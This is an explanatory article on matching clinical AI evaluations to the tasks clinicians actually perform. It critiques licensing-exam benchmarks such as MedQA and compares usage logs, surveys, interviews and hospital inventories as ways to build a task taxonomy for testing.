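# Matching Clinical AI Evaluations to the Tasks Clinicians Perform

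## Clinical AI tools and the exam questions used to test them

Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers use clinical AI in their jobs. This software is built on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply. The end user is the person who reads the output and acts on it. One end user may want a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings (a differential diagnosis), while another may want a short summary of a long medical record before a visit. Each of these is a use case, meaning a job that a particular user brings to the tool in a particular situation. A model can do one job well and another badly, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which job the test resembles. Matching evaluations to tasks means finding out which jobs clinicians bring to these tools and building tests that resemble them.

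Clinicians use the models through several kinds of product. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept any question but have no information about the patient beyond what the user enters. Medical search assistants such as OpenEvidence answer clinical questions from the published literature. Tools built into the electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds each patient's chart, answer questions about the chart open on the screen. Note-writing tools use audio of the consultation to draft a visit note for the clinician to correct and sign. These products make different kinds of errors. For example, a search assistant may miss an important trial, and a note-writing tool may record an examination that never took place.

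### Why the licensing exam became the usual test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare models. The best-known medical benchmark is MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors sit before they may practise. Each item has a vignette (a short description of a patient), a question and a list of answers. In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman began taking lisinopril for high blood pressure two months ago and now has a dry cough. Her lungs are clear. The model must choose a drug to replace lisinopril from a list containing the right answer, losartan, and several wrong ones. A computer can mark the answer instantly.

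Convenience explains much of MedQA's popularity. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, notes that benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, that they need no panel of doctors to grade the answers, and that clinicians understand at once what "passing the USMLE" means. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies AI auditing, says in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that exams are "just the most available medical tests out there". *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams.

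The mismatch is older than the current tools. Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models*, reviewed 84 models that developers had trained on health records or biomedical text, and concluded that the usual test tasks gave little idea of whether a model would be useful to a health system. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, point to a later systematic review of 519 studies, only 5% of which used real patient data. Those studies appeared between January 2022 and February 2024, and the reviewers sorted them by the job the model had to do. Medical knowledge, largely exam questions, took 44.5%. Diagnosis followed with 19.5%, patient education with 17.7% and treatment recommendations with 9.2%. Clinical note-taking came to 0.8%, or four studies, at a time when several American health systems had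 already installed tools for it. Writing prescriptions and assigning billing codes got one study each. By type of language task, 84.2% of the studies involved question answering and 8.9% summarisation. (A study could count under more than one heading.)

In March 2026, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues published a much larger count, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, using language models to help sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Only 19 of the studies with patient data were prospective randomised trials. The rise from 5% to 23% may overstate the change, since the two teams searched and defined categories differently. However, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* reports a share close to the newer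 figure, with 45 of 187 studies (24.1%) using real patient data and another 48 giving too little detail to tell. Studies also still lean towards question answering. Among 157 studies of systems that look up documents before they answer, *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* finds 89 on clinical question answering and 24 on writing summaries or reports.

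### The case against exam benchmarks

Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer objected in NEJM AI in February 2025 that exam questions leave out the complications of real cases. They also argued that the questions can't test other tasks, such as summarising a doctor's notes, and that they reflect what physicians know but omit what nurses and other staff know. In the interview with Science News, Raji also expressed concern that optimism based on exam scores was now leading people to use these systems with real patients. The less a test resembles the setting where people use a tool, the harder it is to see how the tool will fail there.

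Raji also holds that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how real doctors perform, which is a stronger claim than the argument needs. Researchers have spent decades checking licensing exams against what doctors go on to do, as Alaa and colleagues point out, but that research was on people. A medical graduate who knows that losartan can replace lisinopril can usually also read a drug list, notice that a date looks wrong and ask the patient a question. Examiners can assume a graduate has these other skills, but nobody can assume that a language model does.

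In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for traits such as intelligence or depression, which no instrument can measure directly. "Medical knowledge" and "diagnostic reasoning" in a language model are also traits of this kind, and Alaa and colleagues propose checking medical benchmarks the way psychologists check questionnaires.

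Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. For example, people who score high on a depression questionnaire should be more likely to be diagnosed with depression by a psychiatrist. Content validity is how well the items cover the field the test is meant to assess. A researcher who checked this in 1982 for the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire, found that it covered six of the nine official criteria for depression, partly covered two, and omitted agitation. Construct validity, in its older, narrower sense, is how well scores correlate with other measures of the same ability and not with measures of unrelated ones. Most theorists now treat all of this as evidence on a single question, which is what people can conclude from a given score.

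Some evidence suggests that exam scores reflect something besides medical reasoning. Bielick and colleagues cite a stress test in which leading models still gave correct answers after testers removed critical inputs, but failed after minor changes to the prompt.

### Checking MedQA against real notes

Alaa and colleagues tried their proposal on MedQA, using records from a large academic medical centre. They translated the correct answer to each question, a drug or a diagnosis, into a standard medical code. They then used the code to search for ten progress notes in which a physician had listed the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", the section where doctors write what they think is wrong and what they will do about it. For the cough question above, this would mean ten notes on real patients whose plans mention losartan. The models then had to reach the decision from the note,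 without answer choices.

| Model | Accuracy on MedQA | Accuracy on matched real notes | Accuracy on real notes whose exam question the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

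Every model did worse on the real notes than on the exam, and the ranking changed. Llama 3 was second from the bottom on the exam but first on the notes, while GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. (Alaa and colleagues call GPT-4 the exam leader in their text, but PMY MedLlama scored higher in their figures.) They describe the correlation between exam and note performance as modest, but even that seems generous. The rank correlation for these seven models is about −0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Seven models is a small sample, but exam scores would have been a poor way to choose among them.

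The last column shows how well each model decided similar real cases when it had answered the exam question correctly. If a right answer always went with right decisions, every figure would be 1. The highest is 0.56, and the team concludes that a correct exam answer adds little. A more favorable reading is possible. If every question counts equally, JSL MedLlama's scores of 0.37 overall and 0.49 after a right answer imply a score of only about 0.18 after a wrong one, so for that model, knowing the exam answer did go with better decisions. For GPT-4 it made almost no difference, with scores of 0.29 after a right answer and roughly 0.26 after a wrong one.

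The experiment has weaknesses, some of which its authors acknowledge. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, which lowers its score for reasons that may have nothing to do with medicine. Two patients can take losartan for quite different reasons, so a shared answer is a rough way to match a question to a case. All the models' scores on MedQA itself fell as the number of answer choices grew, so some of the drop on real notes probably comes from having no choices to pick from.

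The check on content is easier to interpret. The team extracted the medical concepts from both questions and notes, and sorted both into 15 kinds of clinical situation. MedQA favoured diagnosis over treatment, and real notes held far more concepts per case, many of them irrelevant to the decision. Clinicians reading a chart have to filter out the unnecessary details that question writers remove for exam candidates.

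### What an exam score does predict

There are reasonable arguments for testing clinical AI with exams. A model that doesn't know lisinopril can cause a cough will give poor advice even if it reads the chart well. Rerunning an exam on each new model costs almost nothing. The abilities that help a model pass an exam may also help it with other tasks.

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, tested that last point. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies of clinical performance, and compared how models ranked on each clinical task with how they ranked on various benchmarks. MedQA was the best predictor, with an average rank correlation of 0.59. Models that do better on the exam tend to do better on clinical tasks, but there are many exceptions. The correlation also varied widely by task. It was 0.80 for treatment (on only five tasks), 0.70 for diagnosis,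 0.52 for answering patients' questions and 0.48 for the overall management of a patient. It was 0.28 for information extraction (pulling specific facts out of a clinical text), which is the closest of these to summarising a chart.

Even the overall correlation of 0.59 is probably too high an estimate for live care. Most of the "clinical" results came from vignettes (38.6%), quizzes (22.8%) and board examinations (16.2%), and two-thirds used multiple-choice questions. The correlation was 0.76 where the data came from board examinations, so the overall figure partly reflects how well exams predict other exams. The typical task also included only three or four models, and half the results came from the GPT family.

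GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, predicted clinical performance almost as well as MedQA did, at about 0.54. This supports the idea that models with greater general ability will be better clinical assistants. MedQA itself tracked general benchmarks (0.87) more closely than it tracked other medical ones (0.81), so its scores may mostly measure general reasoning and knowledge rather than medicine in particular.

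A study in Nature Medicine, summarised in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, compared general AI models with specialised medical tools. On licensing questions, Gemini led with 97.4%, ahead of OpenEvidence at 89.6% and the AI tool of UpToDate, a clinical reference service, at 88.4%. In open-ended medical conversations, GPT led with 88.0%, followed by Gemini at 79.3% and Claude at 77.0%, while the two specialised tools scored just over 60%. The general models outscored the specialised tools on both tests, but the top model differed, and Gemini's lead over OpenEvidence grew from eight points on the exam to seventeen in conversation. Exam scores this close to the maximum leave little room to tell good models apart, and *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) opens with the same criticism.

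Models have more room to improve on tests that use clinical text. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The best score without worked examples was 44.8 out of 100. *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, an announcement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where much of the team works, compares that with a score of up to 92 on medical exams. The comparison is partly misleading because the BRIDGE score averages different measures over very different tasks, so 44.8 doesn't mean that the model got 44.8% of the work right. Five worked examples per task raised the best score to 55.5, which suggests that some of the shortfall came from giving answers in the wrong form. The ranges in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, 84–90%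 on knowledge tests and 45–69% on tests of practice, need similar caution because they come from different tests with different scoring rules.

People still often cite a 2024 test as evidence of what models can't do. Bielick and colleagues report that it used 2,400 real patient cases, and that the models could not reliably order the right diagnostic tests, keep following instructions or give consistent answers when the wording of the prompt changed. Those models were from the Llama 2 generation, released in 2023. Bielick and colleagues think such failures are likely to persist in larger models. On diagnosis, at least, later evidence suggests otherwise. Harvard Medical School's *LLM outperformed physicians on clinical tasks spanning published cases* describes a 2026 study in which a model did better than physicians on published cases and on real emergency-room data. The 2024 result is outdated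 as a measure of ability, but testing on real cases is still a good approach.

A model that does well at diagnosis has still not been tested on other clinical tasks. Suppose the woman with the cough is a real patient with eleven years of notes. A doctor who asks for a differential diagnosis supplies the findings and wants the model to add possible causes, such as the lisinopril, asthma, acid reflux or something rarer. If the doctor instead asks for a summary of her chart, they want the model to add nothing to what the notes say, and to keep the one line from 2019 recording that losartan gave her an allergic rash.

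## Finding out what clinicians use AI for

There are four ways to find out what clinicians use AI for. A team can study interaction logs, which record what users typed and what the tool answered. It can survey clinicians, or interview them and watch them work. It can also review a hospital's inventory of the AI tools the hospital has bought, built or approved. The published results seem to contradict each other, mostly because they come from studies of different AI tools.

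### Interaction logs

Chat tools usually store every question, so a log study doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Researchers obtain the log, hide whatever could identify a patient, sort the questions into kinds of task and count them. This takes little work once they have the log, but access is hard to get because logs hold confidential material and belong to a company or a hospital. As a result, most of the people who publish on them are connected with the tool.

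The largest log study appeared in JAMA in October 2026. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues examined 271 million questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians had put to OpenEvidence, a literature search assistant, between January 2024 and June 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9% of the questions concerned clinical decisions and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an article on an Austrian medical news site, reports that treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' questions and drug information 14.1%. These shares come from the 38.8 million questions, about one in seven, that a language model classified. If those questions are typical, physicians asked OpenEvidence roughly 24 million questions about diagnosis.

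The study also found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants averaged 44.5 questions a month each, compared with 37.1 for physicians. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform at 2.54 times the rate that their share of the workforce would predict. Many questions fell outside the asker's own specialty, from 35% among oncologists to 88% among emergency physicians. A question about chest pain can count as cardiology and still be everyday work in an emergency department, so the emergency figure is less alarming than it looks. Even so, a test that assumes the reader is a specialist would suit many of these users badly.

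Jeannot (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence* that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. These ties matter less because the study did not try to measure whether the answers were right.

ChatEHR, a tool that Stanford Medicine built for its own staff, answers questions from the patient's chart rather than the literature. A clinician opens it inside the EHR, chooses which data to load and how far back to go, and types a question. The model has standing instructions to rely only on that patient's notes and not to fill gaps with general medical knowledge. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's first three months. Stanford opened it in September 2025 to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers (including nurse practitioners), and 1,075 people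 took the training and became routine users. Over about 23,000 sessions, users asked for a summary in 30.3% of queries and for specific information from the record, such as whether the patient had recently had chemotherapy, in another 27.6%. About three-quarters of the sessions consisted of one question and one answer.

Stanford staff had SecureGPT, a private web chatbot that wasn't linked to patient charts, so anyone who wanted help with a patient's notes had to copy and paste them in. *Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Unell, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) covers 25,173 SecureGPT chats by 3,913 healthcare professionals from December 2023 to May 2024. The most common use was writing for professional communication (23.9%), followed by learning about medicine (12.5%), general writing (9.7%) and medical research (8.7%). Note-taking accounted for 1.3% and billing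 for 0.35%. More than a third of the chats were unrelated to healthcare.

The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels put an AI assistant inside its EHR that can draw on the chart, hospital procedures and selected published research. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) covers 14,910 conversations by 1,028 physicians, nurses and students between May and October 2025. Finding a specific piece of information accounted for 36.8%, summaries for 26.5%, note writing for 20.7% and clinical decision support for 11.0%.

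The hospital had first run a one-month pilot in which 28 senior physicians asked for a differential diagnosis in 25.1% of 482 conversations. The later share for summaries is similar to the pilot's, but the share for decision support is less than half the pilot's share for diagnosis alone, even though decision support should be the broader category. Griot and colleagues nevertheless write that the later figures mirror the pilot. The pilot physicians were volunteers with a new tool, and some were probably testing what it could do. A team that designed its tests from the pilot log would have given diagnosis more than twice the weight that routine use supports.

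In *Physician Use of Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied 106,942 queries that 989 physicians made to ChatGPT models between August 2023 and April 2024. The physicians, most of them in China, had free access through a website. The study classed 60.2% of the queries as medical research, much of it editing, translation and data analysis, and 12.25% as clinical practice. Clinical questions made up 26.4% of queries from phones but 10.7% of those from computers. Nearly half the participants were under 25, so many of them can't have been practising for long.

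### How a model sorts queries into tasks

People cannot read 38.8 million questions, so researchers use a language model to sort them. Shah and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail to follow step by step.

GPT-4.1 first rewrites each query as a short standard phrase. "Can you please generate a discharge summary for this patient?" becomes "Generate discharge summaries". If the query exactly matches one of about 120 medical tasks in a catalogue, the model must use the catalogue's wording. Otherwise it writes a new phrase of at most ten words, leaving out dates, doses and anything that identifies the patient. A second model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm (k-means clustering) then sorts the phrases into 1,000 groups, each named after the phrase nearest its centre. Finally, the team merges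 groups that lie very close together, leaving 849.

GPT-4.1 also labels each query by type of language task: question answering, text classification, information extraction, summarisation or translation. Queries for the same medical task can get different language-task labels. For example, "Summarize this patient's medical history" and "What is this patient's medical history?" are the same job for the clinician, but the first counts as summarisation and the second as question answering. Question answering was the most common language task at 42.3%, followed by summarisation at 30.6%, although summaries were the most common medical task.

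To check the labels, the team drew 100 queries at random. Two clinicians judged whether the medical labels were appropriate, and two others judged the language labels. On average, they agreed with 73.5% of the medical labels and 69.5% of the language labels. With only 100 queries, either figure could easily be off by eight or nine points. The check was also fairly lenient, because the clinicians judged the model's labels rather than choosing their own. A stricter check would have them label the queries without seeing the model's answer. It would also report how often they agreed with each other, because 73.5% would be a good score for the model if two clinicians agreed on only 80% of labels.

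Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions given to the model. One worked example classifies "Does any of the patient's current medications cause dry mouth?" as a question about drug interactions, although dry mouth is a side effect. In the instructions for language tasks, the example request for a discharge summary has the number for text classification instead of the one for summarisation. Anyone who builds a similar classifier should have a clinician read the prompt before running it on thousands of queries.

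Errors of this size have little effect on the counts for the largest categories, where queries wrongly included and wrongly left out may roughly cancel, but they distort the counts for rare tasks more. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 queries concern drug interactions. A model that recognises 74 of them and mislabels 1% of the other 9,900 as drug interactions will count 173, of which 99 are wrong. If a rare task could lead to serious harm, a person should read the queries before a test designer relies on the count.

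People can also do all the sorting. For *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, three physicians read chat logs from two randomised trials to see how doctors had presented their cases to GPT-4. At least two of them coded each log, they discussed every discrepancy, and the third settled any that remained. This is more trustworthy, but it takes doctors' time and is only practical for small sets of logs. To protect privacy, Griot and colleagues used a model instead. The model was given only the first message of each conversation and its automatic title, and they report no check against human labels.

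### Surveys

A survey can reach clinicians who use any AI tool or none. Its organisers write a list of uses and ask a sample of clinicians to tick those that apply. The American Medical Association ran such a survey in January and February 2026 and reported the results in its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of 1,692 participants, 1,342 answered the question about which of 17 uses they had brought into their practice. The most common was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. The next most common were drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes (28%) and summarising charts (28%). Assistive diagnosis was at 17%.

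In *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the AMA announced that 81% of physicians in this survey use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. The 81% is too high because it includes 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. The full report shows that 72% had at least one use. The 2023 figure includes no unsure group, so the fair comparison is 38% with 72%, a little less than double.

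EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* describes a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in the US, UK, Canada, China, Germany, France and Italy. It found that 92% used generative AI in clinical practice. ChatGPT was the most used tool, at 83%, followed by Gemini (50%), OpenEvidence (36%) and UpToDate's AI search (32%). These shares add up to about 200%, so physicians in the survey used at least two tools on average, and the logs from any one tool would cover only part of what such a physician asks.

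Surveys cost more per answer than logs, and the answers are less precise. People forget, and those who like AI may be more likely to respond. A fixed list of uses misses any that its writers didn't think of, and a ticked box doesn't show how often someone uses AI for that purpose. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) surveyed hospitalists, doctors who look after patients on hospital wards, for *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*. They found that most respondents used AI in fewer than a quarter of their patient encounters, whatever the purpose.

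However, surveys can show what clinicians want or expect to use AI for, including tasks missing from a tool's log because the tool doesn't support them. Between 57% and 58% of the AMA's respondents were enthusiastic about documentation tools that only 28% were using. Of the physicians who thought automating insurance pre-authorisation (getting an insurer's approval before treatment) was relevant to them, about four in ten were already using AI for it or expected to by the end of the year.

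### Why the results disagree

| Source | Tool | Users and period | What the percentages count | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA study, from Harvard Medical School and Gesund.at | OpenEvidence (literature search) | 952,008 US clinicians, Jan 2024–June 2026 | Questions | Treatment and management 33.1%, drug information 14.1%, diagnosis 13.9% |
| Shah and colleagues | ChatEHR (inside the chart) | 1,075 trained users at Stanford, Sept–Dec 2025 | Queries | Summaries 30.3%, record review 27.6% |
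| Griot and colleagues | Assistant inside the chart | 1,028 users in Brussels, May–Oct 2025 | Conversations, by first message | Finding information 36.8%, summaries 26.5%, note writing 20.7%, decision support 11.0% |
| Unell and colleagues | SecureGPT (no link to the chart) | 3,913 users at Stanford, Dec 2023–May 2024 | Chats | Professional writing 23.9%, medical knowledge 12.5%, note-taking 1.3% |
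| Qiu and colleagues | ChatGPT models through a website | 989 physicians, mostly in China, Aug 2023–Apr 2024 | Queries | Medical research 60.2%, clinical practice 12.25% |
| American Medical Association | Any | 1,342 US physicians, Jan–Feb 2026 | Physicians | Research summaries 39%, notes and care plans 30%, chart summaries 28%, diagnosis 17% |
| EMARKETER | Any generative AI | 1,165 physicians in seven countries, March 2026 | Physicians | Any clinical use 92% (no breakdown by task) |

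Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tools, because clinicians use each one for the tasks it makes easy. The best evidence is a pair of studies at the same institution, Stanford. Staff using a chatbot without access to the chart mostly wrote emails and looked things up. When a tool had chart access, users most often asked it for summaries of the chart. The two groups of users were different and the models had improved between the studies, so chart access may not explain the whole difference. But the Brussels results are similar to those from Stanford. Summaries and searches of the record make up 58% of use at Stanford and 63% in Brussels, despite different models, countries and languages.

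Note-taking is another example, accounting for 1.3% of SecureGPT chats but 20.7% of conversations in Brussels, where the assistant could draft from the chart. Unell and colleagues suspected that the low figure reflected workflow obstacles rather than a lack of interest, and the higher figure in Brussels suggests they were right. Someone who planned tests from the SecureGPT log alone would have left out note-taking.

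Radiologists' use of AI also varies by tool. *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026) reports that radiologists used OpenEvidence about a quarter (0.24) as much as their share of the workforce would predict. In ChatEHR, diagnostic radiology was one of the two busiest departments. A radiologist about to read a scan presumably has few questions about treatment guidelines but wants to know why the patient is there.

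Ease can't explain everything. The Brussels assistant could search the literature, yet its users asked for decision support in only 11% of conversations. They may have taken those questions to another tool or to a colleague. The ChatEHR log is weaker evidence on this point because ChatEHR's instructions keep the model from answering general medical questions, and clinicians who are refused a few times will stop asking.

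The studies also sort queries differently. Suppose a doctor asks whether metformin, a diabetes drug, is safe for a patient with poor kidney function. The OpenEvidence study could class this as a question about treatment or about drug information. The Brussels study could count it as decision support or as finding information, and in ChatEHR's language labels it is question answering. Such choices greatly affect Qiu and colleagues' figure for clinical practice. More than half of that 12.25% is "basic medical science", which they illustrate with a question about how iron metabolism relates to a form of cell death. Without that category, about 5.5% of the queries concern clinical medicine, medication or surgery.

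The percentage of physicians who use AI for a task is also a different measure from the percentage of queries about that task. Suppose a doctor uses a note-writing tool at 300 visits a month and asks a chatbot for a differential diagnosis three times. A survey would count that doctor once for notes and once for diagnosis, while a count of uses would show 100 notes for every diagnosis. A chat log would omit the notes, because the note-writing tool works from audio and usually belongs to another company. These tools are widespread, and Griot and colleagues mention one that Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, gave to more than 7,000 physicians. None of the five logs in the table covers that kind of work.

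### What a log leaves out

In the earlier example of the woman with the lisinopril cough, her doctor spends a few minutes looking through eleven years of notes for past drug reactions, gives up, and asks a search assistant what to prescribe instead. The assistant suggests losartan, with references. The log contains one treatment question and one reasonable answer, but not the doctor's abandoned search, the 2019 note about the rash, or what happened after the patient took the drug.

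When clinicians try AI for a task and give up, the low usage is easy to mistake for low demand. A clinician who tries a tool on discharge summaries, dislikes the result and goes back to typing leaves one or two queries in the log, with no record of why they stopped. In the Brussels pilot, 5 of the 28 physicians stopped after a first try. After the hospital-wide launch, 467 of the 1,028 users did not use the assistant every week. At Stanford, about 85% of the clinicians with access to ChatEHR had not become routine users after three months.

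Logs also reveal little about needs that no tool serves. Users sometimes complain about these gaps, and their complaints are more useful than usage counts. One physician in the Brussels pilot wrote that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not to pathology, which "would be very useful". At Stanford, as soon as ChatEHR could load records from other hospitals, users expected it to read scanned documents as well. But most users learn what a tool can't do and stop asking for it without reporting the gap.

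It is also hard to find out what clinicians did with the answers. The OpenEvidence study measured neither the accuracy of the answers nor their effect on patients. A resident's question about sepsis could have been about a current patient or an upcoming exam. Ratings help only a little. Brussels users rated fewer than 1% of answers, 90 favourably and 100 unfavourably, while about 5% of ChatEHR users gave feedback, two-thirds of it positive. With so few raters, the difference between the hospitals means little. Users may leave an answer unrated because it was good enough, because they are busy, or because they didn't notice a mistake. Shah and colleagues had to compare summaries with charts to estimate how many unsupported claims the summaries contained.

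Even a clear complaint may need checking. In the Brussels pilot, users reported only one hallucination, a statement that the patient was being considered for palliative care. The chart didn't mention this, but the physician added that it was true. The team had discussed it but not yet written it down.

### Interviews and observation

Interviews are the most direct way to learn about unmet needs. During ChatEHR's pilot, which grew from 15 users to 150 in the first half of 2025, Shah and colleagues interviewed 15 physicians, nurses, case managers and billing leaders. They used a standard script to ask which parts of the work were painful, what people would wish for if anything were possible, and what particular difficulties they faced. They also surveyed pilot users twice and showed screenshots and videos to a group of 40 nurses. Some of the feedback led directly to changes in the product,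 including more data sources and the option to choose a time range.

The Brussels team began even earlier, with workshops where physicians learned what language models do and then proposed and ranked uses for them. Their top choice was better access to patient information, the literature and hospital procedures. Finding information was later the most common use in the log. This match is encouraging but partly circular, because the team had built the assistant to do what the physicians asked for.

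A clinician who has to list every task from memory will leave some out, so it helps to provide a structure. *Enabling doctor-centric medical AI with LLMs through workflow-aligned tasks and benchmarks* brought 16 medical experts together to name the tasks in four phases of care: before diagnosis, diagnosis, treatment and after treatment. They named 22 tasks in total, and the researchers then surveyed licensed physicians to check that the tasks were realistic.

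People still leave things out when they describe their own work, which is the reason to watch them do it. An observer follows a clinician through a clinic or a shift and writes down each time they look something up, retype something, phone a colleague or give up. The notes should include tasks that don't involve AI, since a useful tool might take over some of them. In the case above, an observer would have seen the doctor scrolling through old notes and could have asked what they were looking for. Timing the work also helps. Emergency physicians at the Brussels hospital needed an average of 20 minutes per patient to go through the documents before a consultation, and in the pilot they relied on summaries for that preparation more than any other group did.

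Interviews and observation are slow. A day of observation covers only one clinician, and night shifts, rare emergencies and small departments are easy to miss. The clinicians who volunteer tend to like technology. People also behave differently when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect), and Griot and colleagues think this inflated the amount of feedback in their pilot. These methods are therefore good for discovering that a task exists, but they give poor estimates of how common it is. It makes sense to interview and observe a few people in each role first, then use a log or survey to count how often they do each task.

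### Hospital inventories

To make an inventory, someone lists each AI tool with its supplier, purpose, department and responsible person, using purchase contracts, IT records and the files of whichever committee approves new software. A hospital that already reviews its AI tools will have most of this information. Stanford has had a formal process for proposing, assessing and monitoring them since 2023. Saint-Luc had to notify the Belgian medicines agency of its assistant as a medical device made in-house, and it documented the assistant's intended use and known limitations. Making the inventory and keeping it current mainly takes staff time.

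The main advantage of an inventory is that it includes AI that nobody chats with, which a study of the chat log would miss. Stanford runs seven automations, which apply fixed instructions to many charts without a clinician typing anything. Stanford's projects of this kind include looking for patients who could move to a less intensive site or who may qualify for hospice care, checking for infections after surgery, and extracting the key facts from orthopaedic referrals. The first of these saves staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day by hand, which is more than a third of the roughly 300 queries a day that Shah and colleagues estimate for the whole chat window.

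An inventory will also miss whatever the hospital hasn't approved. Two-thirds of the hospitalists in Bagla and colleagues' survey had taken up AI without any institutional oversight. The available tools also change. OpenEvidence, for example, withdrew from the European Union in spring 2026. Whoever compiles the list should therefore ask staff what they use on their own phones, and make clear that nobody will get into trouble for answering. A tool's official purpose is also a poor guide to its use. ChatEHR's chat window would be a single entry in an inventory, but its users gave it 849 kinds of task.

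## Turning observed uses into a list of tasks to test

Nobody can build a good test for each of the 849 kinds of task in the ChatEHR log. A team starts with a use-case map, which records which users bring which tasks to an AI tool, how often, and what is at stake. It then has to sort those uses into a task taxonomy, an ordered list of tasks grouped into categories and subcategories. A task missing from this list will probably go untested without anyone noticing.

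### Building the list

The best-documented example is MedHELM, a set of medical benchmarks built mainly by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe its three-level taxonomy. A category is a broad area of work, such as clinical decision support. A subcategory is a group of related tasks, such as supporting diagnostic decisions. A task is a single action, such as generating a differential diagnosis. Each category has a definition, a rule for what belongs in it and a note of who does the work.

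MedHELM's candidate tasks came from the review of 519 studies described earlier, few of which used real patient data. That makes the review an odd source for a list of real work. A published study shows that a researcher thought a task was worth testing, but not that clinicians use AI for it. A hospital would do better to collect candidates from its own logs, interviews, observation and inventory, and then check a published list for tasks it missed.

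The next step is to group the candidates. Bedi and colleagues did this with one clinician, sorting tasks by their function in care, and arrived at 98 tasks in 21 subcategories and five categories. To see how grouping works, suppose that the doctor of the woman with the lisinopril cough types four requests:

- "Has she ever reacted to a blood pressure drug?"
- "List her allergies, including any that are only in the notes."
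- "Summarise her history for today's visit."
- "What can I give her instead of lisinopril?"

The first two requests can count as one task, because both involve finding past drug reactions in the chart and the worst mistake is to miss a reaction. The summary is a separate task, since it requires selecting what matters from eleven years of notes. The last request depends on medical knowledge from outside the chart.

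Deciding how finely to divide the tasks takes judgement. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), an article by members of the MedHELM team, describes the aim as balancing specific and general tasks. A reasonable rule is to split a task if a model could do one part well and the other badly, or if mistakes in the two parts would harm patients differently. There is little reason to split a task if the same test cases would serve for both parts.

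Dividing tasks more finely also requires more test cases. Suppose a model gets a task right 80% of the time. On a test of 25 cases, its score could easily fall anywhere from about 64% to 96% by chance. With 100 cases, the range narrows to about 72–88%. At 100 cases per task, a list of 22 tasks requires 2,200 cases, MedHELM's final list of 121 requires 12,100, and ChatEHR's 849 would require 84,900.

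Each task also needs a written definition, because clinicians use the same word for different jobs. In one Chinese taxonomy, "triage" means recommending a hospital department for a patient's symptoms. In MedHELM it means sorting patients' messages, and to an emergency nurse it means deciding who can safely wait. A model's score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of how well it would do the others.

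Finally, clinicians should check the list. MedHELM's designers gave 29 clinicians from 14 specialties a survey that took about half an hour. In the first part, the clinicians assigned each of the 21 subcategories to one of the five categories, and they agreed with the designers 96.7% of the time. This suggests that the names are clear, but the exercise was easy, since most people could guess that "documenting patient visits" belongs under "clinical note generation". Stanford HAI's article describes the figure as agreement with the task definitions, which makes the check sound stronger than it was.

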